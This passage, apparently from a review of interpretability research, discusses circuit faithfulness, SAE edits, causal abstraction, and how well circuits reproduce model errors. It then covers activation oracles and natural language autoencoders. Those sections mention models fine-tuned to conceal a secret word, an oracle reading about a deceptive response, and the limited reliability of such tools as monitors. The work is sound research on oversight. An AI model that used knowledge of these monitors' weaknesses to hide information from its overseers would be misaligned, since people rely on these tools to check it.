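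The two groups also disagree about the evidence. The direction in the feedforward block made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of swaps, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Their own results were similar, at 4% in the block and 70% in the residual stream. They add that a percentage reduction in the right name's lead can look impressive when little has changed. For example, the lead halves if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component's effect matters even if it doesn't change the answer, because three components with this much influence would change it.

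The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "illusion". Both groups accept the algebra, and both find the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the original paper's published version in 2024. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) think the dispute depends on what an explanation is for. A direction that lets researchers predict and control the output may be good enough for some purposes.

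To explain an error, we need to know what happened in the ordinary run. On either view, the feedforward block is a poor candidate for the cause in that run, because even if it contains two signals that cancel, its net contribution to the difference between the sentences is close to zero. Swapping the whole layer as well as the chosen direction is therefore an easy check.

Che and Li edited the residual stream in their audit, so this construction is not a direct objection to their results. But they found another way that the details of an edit can change the conclusion.

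### Two ways to write the same value

For their positive case, Che and Li used the 147 grammar features that Marks and colleagues had identified in Pythia-70M. These features are spread over six places in the residual stream and help the model choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". Che and Li made 232 pairs of singular and plural sentence beginnings with new nouns, such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", and copied the features' values from one beginning to the other in each pair.

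They wrote these values in two ways. The decoder update adds each feature's decoder direction, multiplied by the desired change in that feature's value, but the SAE's encoder often outputs values slightly different from the ones requested. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder output almost exactly the requested values.

| Measure | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
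|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the right verb after installation | 229 of 232 | 230 of 232 |
| Installation | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| Removal | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Rescue | 0.877 | 0.560 |

The two updates are equally good when judged by the verb alone. But they differ by 15 percentage points on installation, which measures sufficiency, and by 32 points on rescue. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero, but the interval for the difference on removal includes it.

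The logits show how the verbs can agree while the fractions differ. On the plural beginnings, the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's averaged −3.21. On the singular ones it averaged 4.10, so the natural contrast was 7.32. Installing the singular values in the plural beginnings raised the average to 3.71 with the decoder update and 2.64 with the other. Both are well above zero, so the model nearly always prefers the singular verb, but only the first comes close to 4.10:

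$$\frac{3.71 + 3.21}{7.32} \approx 0.95 \qquad \frac{2.64 + 3.21}{7.32} \approx 0.80$$

So the more exact update was less faithful to the model's behaviour. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, and very different changes to the residual stream can produce the same encoder output. Suppose an encoder reads only the first of two numbers, while the feature's decoder direction is $(1, 1)$. Adding either $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 0)$ raises the encoder's output by 1. If the next layer uses only the second number, only the $(1, 1)$ edit affects it.

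A low sufficiency score may therefore reflect a poor method of setting the feature's value, even when the feature carries the information. Writing the value through an SAE decoder is not always better. When Che and Li did this with their dense directions for known and unknown names, most of the resulting change was at right angles to the direction they were testing, so they set the value along that direction directly.

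### Many explanations for one small network

Even if a researcher avoids both problems and finds a set of components that passes every test, a different set might pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues looked for this in networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. They fixed the behaviour and the standard for a valid explanation, then counted the explanations that met it.

Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. It can also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then output 1 if either holds. An explanation has to state which steps the network uses and where it computes them.

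Researchers can start by looking for a circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit's units as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for units that match its steps under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

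Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

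These totals exaggerate the disagreement, partly because adding one harmless connection to a circuit counts as a new explanation. More importantly, a circuit passes the test if it can produce the behaviour by itself, even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. Removal and rescue are meant to show that the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring evidence that the excluded components don't matter. They also acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. The interchange results are harder to dismiss, because interchange is among the stricter tests in use.

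*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why a behaviour can have several explanations. The first is underspecification, where the data fit several explanations equally well. This mainly affects probes and SAEs, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. The second is overdetermination, where the network actually contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. This mainly affects causal tests, and the remedy is to use more targeted interventions.

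The same difficulty arises when explaining errors. Lee and colleagues warn that several features can appear to influence one behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause. In the timetable case, changing a "Saturday" feature might correct the answer, but so might changing a feature for "the row above". Testing the model on a new timetable with Saturday listed below Sunday would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still gives Saturday's time, the row's position is not the reason.

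### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The results of interchange tests also depend on how freely researchers may define what they swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, the theory behind many of these tests. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's steps, so that swapping a step's value has the same effect in both. Researchers usually use a linear map, where each step corresponds to a direction or a set of directions, but the theory doesn't require the map to be linear.

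Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
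- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, each input produces a unique activation pattern. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore work like a lookup table, pairing every swap with some activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The match between the algorithm and the network then comes from the map's flexibility and is no evidence of how the network works.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with random weights against an algorithm for naming the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, the models' outputs matched the algorithm's predictions after 100% of swaps. Linear maps came close to this only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed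 the model's own.

One reply is that a map can exist without being a real discovery. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed on names that had not appeared in training. Wu and colleagues similarly object that the landmark experiment in the dispute over illusions fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, so the search could succeed just by forcing the second answer. The usual check on new inputs catches this kind of overfitting.

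Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable when there is independent reason to believe the model represents the concept linearly. But the test then depends on the representation being linear, which it can't establish. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests the maps had partly learned the task.

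SAE features are less prone to this problem than directions found by a search, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations rather than to change a particular answer. The problem returns if a researcher tries thousands of features and keeps the one that gives the desired output.

### Are neurons better units than SAE features?

SAEs are also unstable, since the features they find depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose saw this in several layers of three language models. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a definitive list of what the model uses.

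If changing a "Saturday" feature corrects the time, the edit did change what later layers received, even if another SAE would have divided the information differently.

One way to avoid the problem is not to use a second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a model's own neurons are the right units. Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons to save space.

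Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in the image model InceptionV1, now thinks the field misread that evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks saved space by superposition, the smaller versions should have had neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

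Cammarata's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B are that about 90% of the units examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to be extensions of an earlier one. For example, one neuron responded to "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

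Doubts about treating neurons as units predate the essay. Sutter and colleagues describe the evidence for doing so as mostly indirect, and note that many studies find concepts spread over several neurons. A neuron is one direction among many, so methods that look for directions can find everything that neuron-only methods can, and more. In Sutter and colleagues' small network for comparing pairs of inputs, maps restricted to neurons generally matched the algorithms worst. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that no single attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 carried usable information about the order of the names, but the heads together did.

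These objections don't refute Cammarata's estimates, because a neuron can have one recognisable function while the model combines many neurons to represent something else. Some computations do seem to rely heavily on very few neurons, such as those behind the true-or-false verdicts that Ahmad and colleagues studied. But even when a neuron is easy to interpret, researchers need causal tests to show that it caused an error.

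Neurons make these tests simpler because there is no encoder and decoder that could be mismatched, and no second network whose seed could change the result. Copying a neuron's value from another input adds to the residual stream exactly what that neuron contributes on that input. But other neurons may normally cancel that contribution, so researchers would still need to swap the whole block for comparison.

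## Do explanations of correct answers also account for wrong ones?

Researchers often explain a model's behaviour with a circuit, a small part of the network that they propose as the mechanism for a task. They usually choose tasks that the model does well, then check that the circuit does them about as well as the whole model. A circuit can pass this check without reproducing the model's mistakes. In the most direct tests so far, most circuits reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its wrong ones.

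### How researchers find and score a circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small to find their circuit for naming the recipient. They replaced what one attention head sends directly to the logits with what it sends on a sentence with three unrelated names, while leaving its effects on other heads unchanged. This method, called path patching, identified the name movers. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input.

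The resulting circuit has 26 heads and works in three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, inhibition heads steer the name movers away from that name, and the name movers copy the other name. The circuit also includes two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Later methods automate the search and choose individual connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates the effect of every connection from gradients and keeps the connections with the largest estimates. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which improves the estimates by using gradients at several points between two inputs. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

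To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, define the score as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is an average difference between two answers' logits and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. If $m$ is 3.5 for the model, 3.2 for the circuit and 0.1 for the empty circuit, the score is 3.1/3.4, or 0.91. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio, without the empty circuit, and their 26 heads scored 87%.

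### What an average can hide

Suppose a model gets 991 of 1,000 sentences right, with the right name ahead by 3.6 logits on average. On the other nine, the right name trails by 0.5. The model's average lead over all the sentences is 3.563. Suppose a circuit has the same leads on the 991 sentences but puts the right name ahead by 0.5 on the other nine. The circuit's average lead is 3.572, so it scores 100.3% by the simpler ratio even though it reproduces none of the model's errors.

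In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the 26-head circuit's faithfulness scores varied widely between individual prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The average also changed with details of the ablation, such as whether it removed whole heads or only connections.

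uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the sentences on which the circuit's predictions differ most from the model's. In many of the worst cases, the object that changes hands was a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that components outside the circuit become active for romantic objects, though they didn't test this.

### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

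None of these studies separated the prompts a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, did so. They give the model a fixed list of possible answers for each prompt and count the one with the highest logit as its choice. They then measure how often the circuit makes the same choice:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\text{same choice} \mid \text{model right}) \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\text{same choice} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

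The circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. Here is an invented example with eight questions and three possible answers.

| Correct answer | Model's choice | Circuit's choice | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Yes |
| B | B | B | Yes |
| C | C | C | Yes |
| A | A | B | No |
| A | B | B | Yes |
| B | C | B | No |
| C | A | B | No |
| A | C | A | No |

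The model is right on the first four questions, and the circuit agrees on three of them, so $A_{\text{ok}}$ is 75%. The model is wrong on the last four, and the circuit agrees on one, so $A_{\text{err}}$ is 25%. The circuit does better on the task than the model, with five correct answers to the model's four, but it is a poor explanation of the model's errors.

The name task has only two possible answers, the two people in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, and it got 884 wrong. Using mean ablation, they scored four circuits on all the errors and a sample of 10,000 correct answers.

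| Circuit | Average score | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits do worse than chance at reproducing the model's errors. A coin toss would reproduce half of them, but the circuits usually give the right name when the model gives the wrong one. EAP-IG does best, but its circuit keeps 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for ACDC and fewer than 270 for Edge Pruning.

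When the replacement values came from individual sentences instead of averages, the 26 heads reproduced more of the errors (40.6%) but fewer of the correct answers (91.2%). The gap between the two rates shrank for all four circuits but remained at least 46 percentage points.

The three automated methods were designed to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes. They may have failed because the model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 sentences used to find the circuits. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At those rates, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors on the 100,000 sentences, but about 7,600 fewer of its correct answers.

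### How ablation can correct the model

Part of a model can make fewer mistakes than the whole. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found one way this can happen. They repeated the recipient's name by adding a mention of Mary being happy before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so a circuit that discards repeated names should fail. But the correct name led the other by 2.72 logits in the 26-head circuit and only 2.12 in the full model. With a third mention of Mary, the leads were 3.17 and 1.23.

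The ablation caused this because the circuit keeps the path from John's second mention to the heads that detect repetition, but not the corresponding paths from Mary's name. The circuit therefore loses the information that Mary is also repeated, and always steers away from John. The full model receives both signals and is less confident. Nainani and colleagues did not see this effect in the original sentences, so it doesn't directly explain the 884 errors. But it shows that ablating the rest of a model can remove the influences that pull it towards a wrong answer.

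In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a follow-up to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by some of the same researchers, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether ablation also misleads researchers choosing between circuits. They compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. For three of the four tasks in pretrained language models, they counted a circuit as better if it matched the model's answers, including its mistakes, more often on new prompts. Depending on the method, the usual kind of ablation score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

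Many of these were near ties, since the preferred circuit was worse by only 1 or 2 percentage points on average and the test used 100 prompts per task. Geng and colleagues therefore picked 100 cases in which the wrong preference persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the signals that ablation had replaced, without changing the circuits themselves. In 96 cases, at least one choice of signals reversed the preference. This high success rate is less surprising given that they tried up to 50 choices per case, some of which restored most of the missing signals. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, which is good evidence that the ablation contributed to the wrong preference.

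However, their measure of behaviour combines correct answers and errors, so on the name task a circuit could match 99% of the model's answers without reproducing any of its errors.

### Other tasks and larger models

Errors are much more common in the docstring task. A small four-layer model takes the start of a Python function and its documentation, and picks the next argument from 14 candidates. It got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Chance would be about 7%, so this circuit carries information about which wrong answer the model will give.

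The exception depends on the type of ablation. When Zhang and colleagues instead used constants trained to make the circuit's output match the model's, the same circuit reproduced 89.9% of correct answers and 60.0% of errors. The gap between these two rates can also shrink because a circuit reproduces fewer correct answers. For a circuit of eight heads that researchers had found by hand, switching from mean ablation to ablation with values from other prompts reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

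Zhang and colleagues also applied EAP-IG to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. All three answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, and Llama also did subtraction. On the harder ARC questions, Gemma got 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuits wrong. A circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors.

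Mueller and colleagues tried to make scoring fairer to errors by using two scores. The first rewards components that help with the task. The second measures how far the circuit's score is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, and they recommend it for explaining a model's full behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. On the harder ARC questions, Gemma's circuits scored 0.055 on the second measure, where 0 is perfect. But this measure still averages over right and wrong answers, and 90% of its weight falls on circuits with at least a tenth of the model's connections. A small circuit could therefore fail to account for many errors without changing the average much.

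### Are the errors only close calls?

One objection is that a model's wrong answers tend to win by small margins. If the right name trails by 0.2 logits, any approximation of the model could easily reverse the order, and the circuit's failure to reproduce the error would be weak evidence about what the circuit leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits. For the larger models, the margin explained much of the difference between correct answers and errors in several cases. On the harder ARC questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama's connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. It reproduced only 46.7% of the correct answers with narrow margins, which reversed the gap. On the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained for Gemma with circuits of 5% to 20% of its connections.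 Only 20 of the 56 subtraction errors had a suitable match, too few for a firm conclusion.

In the name task, 805 of the 884 errors had a partner, and large gaps remained under mean ablation.

| Circuit | All correct answers | Narrow correct answers | Errors with similar margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 26 heads | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
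| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The circuits favor the right name both when the model was narrowly correct and when it was narrowly wrong. If they were noisy copies of the model, they should fail to reproduce narrow correct answers about as often as narrow errors. This answers the objection for the name task, but it doesn't mean that the circuits explain the narrow correct answers well. A rule that always gave the right name would reproduce 100% of those answers and none of the errors. The circuits may be missing whatever made the model's margin small in both groups.

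### Restoring what the circuit left out

To find what was missing, Zhang and colleagues tried adding attention heads to the original 26. They considered 3,574 additions, each a single head at one position in the sentence, such as the last token or the recipient's name. At each step they used gradients to shortlist additions and then tested them. They favoured those that reproduced more errors, with penalties for losing too many correct answers and for making the circuit larger. The search ended with 63 additions, which they tested on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong.

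| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The original 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| With comparable random additions | 17.3–41.3% | Not given |
| The original, with its logits shifted towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The random additions raised agreement on errors to a median of 29.3%, so some of the improvement comes from having a larger circuit, but the selected additions raised it far more. The last row shows that the improvement also isn't just a general bias towards the wrong name. With values from individual sentences instead of averages, the selected additions raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%, so the result doesn't depend on mean ablation.

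The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. That is a net gain of 31 in 26,000, or about 0.1%, so a single measure of agreement would barely change. The loss on correct answers may be somewhat larger than this test suggests, because agreement on them fell by 0.85 points in a check on another 5,200 sentences.

The search shows that heads outside the original circuit carry information about the model's errors. A different set of additions might work too, since many different circuits can pass the same test as the one with these 63.

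### How an object can change the name

Zhang and colleagues then traced how the additions produced the 137 recovered errors. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The answer should be Sara, but the model chooses Courtney.

An attention score depends on two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. The name movers' queries depend on the inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from Courtney. The added heads bring in information about the object, the bone, which changes what the inhibition heads read from Courtney's second mention. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy her name.

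To test this route, the researchers inserted the change in the inhibition heads' signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. The circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 sentences. The heads that normally produce the right name can therefore produce the wrong one when they receive a different signal.

They also tested the object itself by replacing it with "snack" in a copy of each sentence and giving the added heads the information from "snack" instead of the original object. Everything else still came from the original sentence, including how strongly the heads attended to the object. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they repeated the test with the inhibition heads' outputs held at their earlier values, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the inhibition heads, but the other 39 corrections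 must have another cause.

This is good evidence that most of these errors depend on the object, at least in the enlarged circuit. It doesn't show why "bone" causes them. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of such sentences wrong, so information from almost any other object might have corrected them too. Testing several replacement words would help show whether the cause is the word's meaning, its spelling or how often it appears near names.

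The original circuit also omits the effect of five first-layer heads on the correct name. In a sentence where the model chooses "Vanessa" instead of "Katie", these heads change how the model represents "Katie", and so change the keys that the name movers use to find it. The ordinary name movers then retrieve "Katie" less, and a negative name mover retrieves it more and lowers its logit. Copying only the changed keys at the correct name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys at other positions reproduced none.

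The changed queries reproduced 120 errors and the changed keys 35. These counts add up to 155, so either change alone must be able to produce at least 18 of the errors. It may be impossible to attribute those errors to just one of the two changes.

### Why two studies count such different numbers of errors

GPT-2 small gets 0.9% of sentences wrong in this study but 20.3% in the "keys" audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, although both use the same task. The rates differ mainly because the studies score answers differently. Zhang and colleagues compare only the logits of the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and count any first word other than the right name as a failure.

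Mueller and colleagues scored the same models both ways on their own version of the task. GPT-2 small was right 92% of the time when it wrote freely and 100% of the time when it had to choose between the names. Llama 3.1 8B was right 71% and 100% of the time, respectively. GPT-2 small's 8% failure rate when writing freely is close to the 7.5% that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found for objects other than keys. The sentences differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the scoring rule and the word "keys" together account for most of the difference between 0.9% and 20.3%.

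The two studies are therefore mostly about different errors, and an explanation of one kind may not apply to the other.

Even so, both found that the object matters, as did uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, whose examples included kisses and necklaces. The three-step account of the circuit doesn't mention the object, so someone who used that account to diagnose the model's mistakes would look only at the names.

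### Reproducing an error and explaining it

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on correct answers and on errors separately, for circuits of several sizes. They describe reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation. The test is necessary for circuits meant to explain everything the model does on a task, but a circuit meant only to show how the model can get the right answer doesn't have to reproduce its mistakes.

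One of their own experiments shows why the test isn't sufficient. A circuit for Qwen 2.5 0.5B reproduced 38.5% of the model's errors on the harder ARC questions. The researchers then added a fixed amount to the logit of each answer letter, chosen to make the circuit's answers match the model's. On 169 held-out questions, agreement rose to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on correct answers. The circuit itself had not changed, so the better match was no evidence that it contained the cause of the errors.

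## Can written descriptions of a model's activations be trusted?

Someone has to work out what features and circuits mean, but some newer tools describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic used two of these tools, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, on Claude Opus 4.6. The activation oracles' answers mentioned a deceptive response after "491" and a standard answer of 48. Both tools are language models, so they can write a fluent, detailed sentence even when the activation doesn't support it.

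### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. The oracle receives a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After its second layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

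This scaling keeps the activation's direction but discards its length. The oracle then writes an answer.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it specified for the assistant. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the task was to give up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The researchers could check every answer against a text they had. None of the examples required explaining why a model gave a particular output.

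Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, the models were fine-tuned on made-up biographies. Oracles for three open models gave the right detail about a person around 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 gave it 35% of the time. The oracles can therefore recover some information that isn't in the prompt, but most of their answers in these tests were wrong. The researchers warn that the oracles often guess and were not trained to express uncertainty.

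Repeating a question helps identify guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. This check removes unstable guesses but can't detect a mistake the oracle makes every time.

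### From an activation to text and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by training two copies of the model together, with the original activation as the only target:

1. They take an activation $h$ from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to a length of 1.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
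3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat{h}$. It has no layers beyond the one that $h$ came from.
4. Training reduces the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns to predict $h$ from the text, and the verbaliser earns more reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

Step 4 does not require readable English. The descriptions are readable because both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation, and because a penalty during the main training discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from that style.

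The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, training reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, up from the 0.3 to 0.4 that is typical after the summary stage.

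### Why false sentences survive

The training objective rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor produce the right vector, and a false description can do this too. In one case, the description of a model's activations on a text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not mention.

Suppose the activation is (3, 2), where the first number tracks Korean history and the second tracks official records. The reconstructor turns the true description "an old text" into (1, 1), with a squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. It turns the false description "a quotation from the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" into (2.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so training would favour the false description.

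Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from real descriptions to see how much each one mattered. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so the damage from deleting a single claim is a poor guide to whether that claim is true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured a similar gap in one released autoencoder. In all 320 comparisons, its reconstructor matched an activation better using the activation's own description than using one from another conversation.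 When the alternative was a fluent description that differed in one false claim, the original gave the better match only 60.2% of the time. With a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is compatible with chance.

The second test may be somewhat unfair to the autoencoder. Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's own description was true, so the test may sometimes have compared two false claims.

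### How much is invented

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text up to the activation. In a separate test, it was given only the description and had to identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, or pick the true continuation from ten options.

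| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Properties identified | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The descriptions convey the general content well but get most of the details wrong. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly suggested that the text was about someone's real name, but gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

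The first column probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a description of that plan is correct, but it counts as unsupported because the word isn't in the text yet.

Findings differ on whether training makes the descriptions contain more invented claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

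Lek and colleagues also tried rewarding descriptions for making the observed activation more probable, instead of for leading to one best guess. This reduced the share of claims with no support in the text from 78–84% to 61–73%. The descriptions were about as useful as before, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

### Does the description come from the activation?

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model's own processing. Activations retain much of the prompt, so a describer can recover the text and answer from that, a problem known as text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier trained describer, similar to an oracle, with the same model given only the text. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% in both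 roles. Ministral 8B averaged 61% as the describer and 68% with only the text. Correct answers to such questions are therefore not evidence that a describer has read anything beyond the prompt.

They also found that describers often answer from their own knowledge when the model under study lacks it. This is a particular problem when explaining invented facts. A describer that has the right answer could include it in its description of the activation, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had the answer and failed to use it.

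Text inversion can't explain every result, though. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical text to three fine-tuned versions of the same model, each concealing a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). Across four such sets of models, the descriptions named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Because the text was the same, the differences between the descriptions must have come from the activations.

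### The recommended checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes and are suspicious of specific details. They check factual claims against the original text and give more weight to claims that recur across tokens. When they described each of the last ten tokens of a text, true claims recurred more often than false ones. But recurrence is limited evidence, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead to the same mistake.

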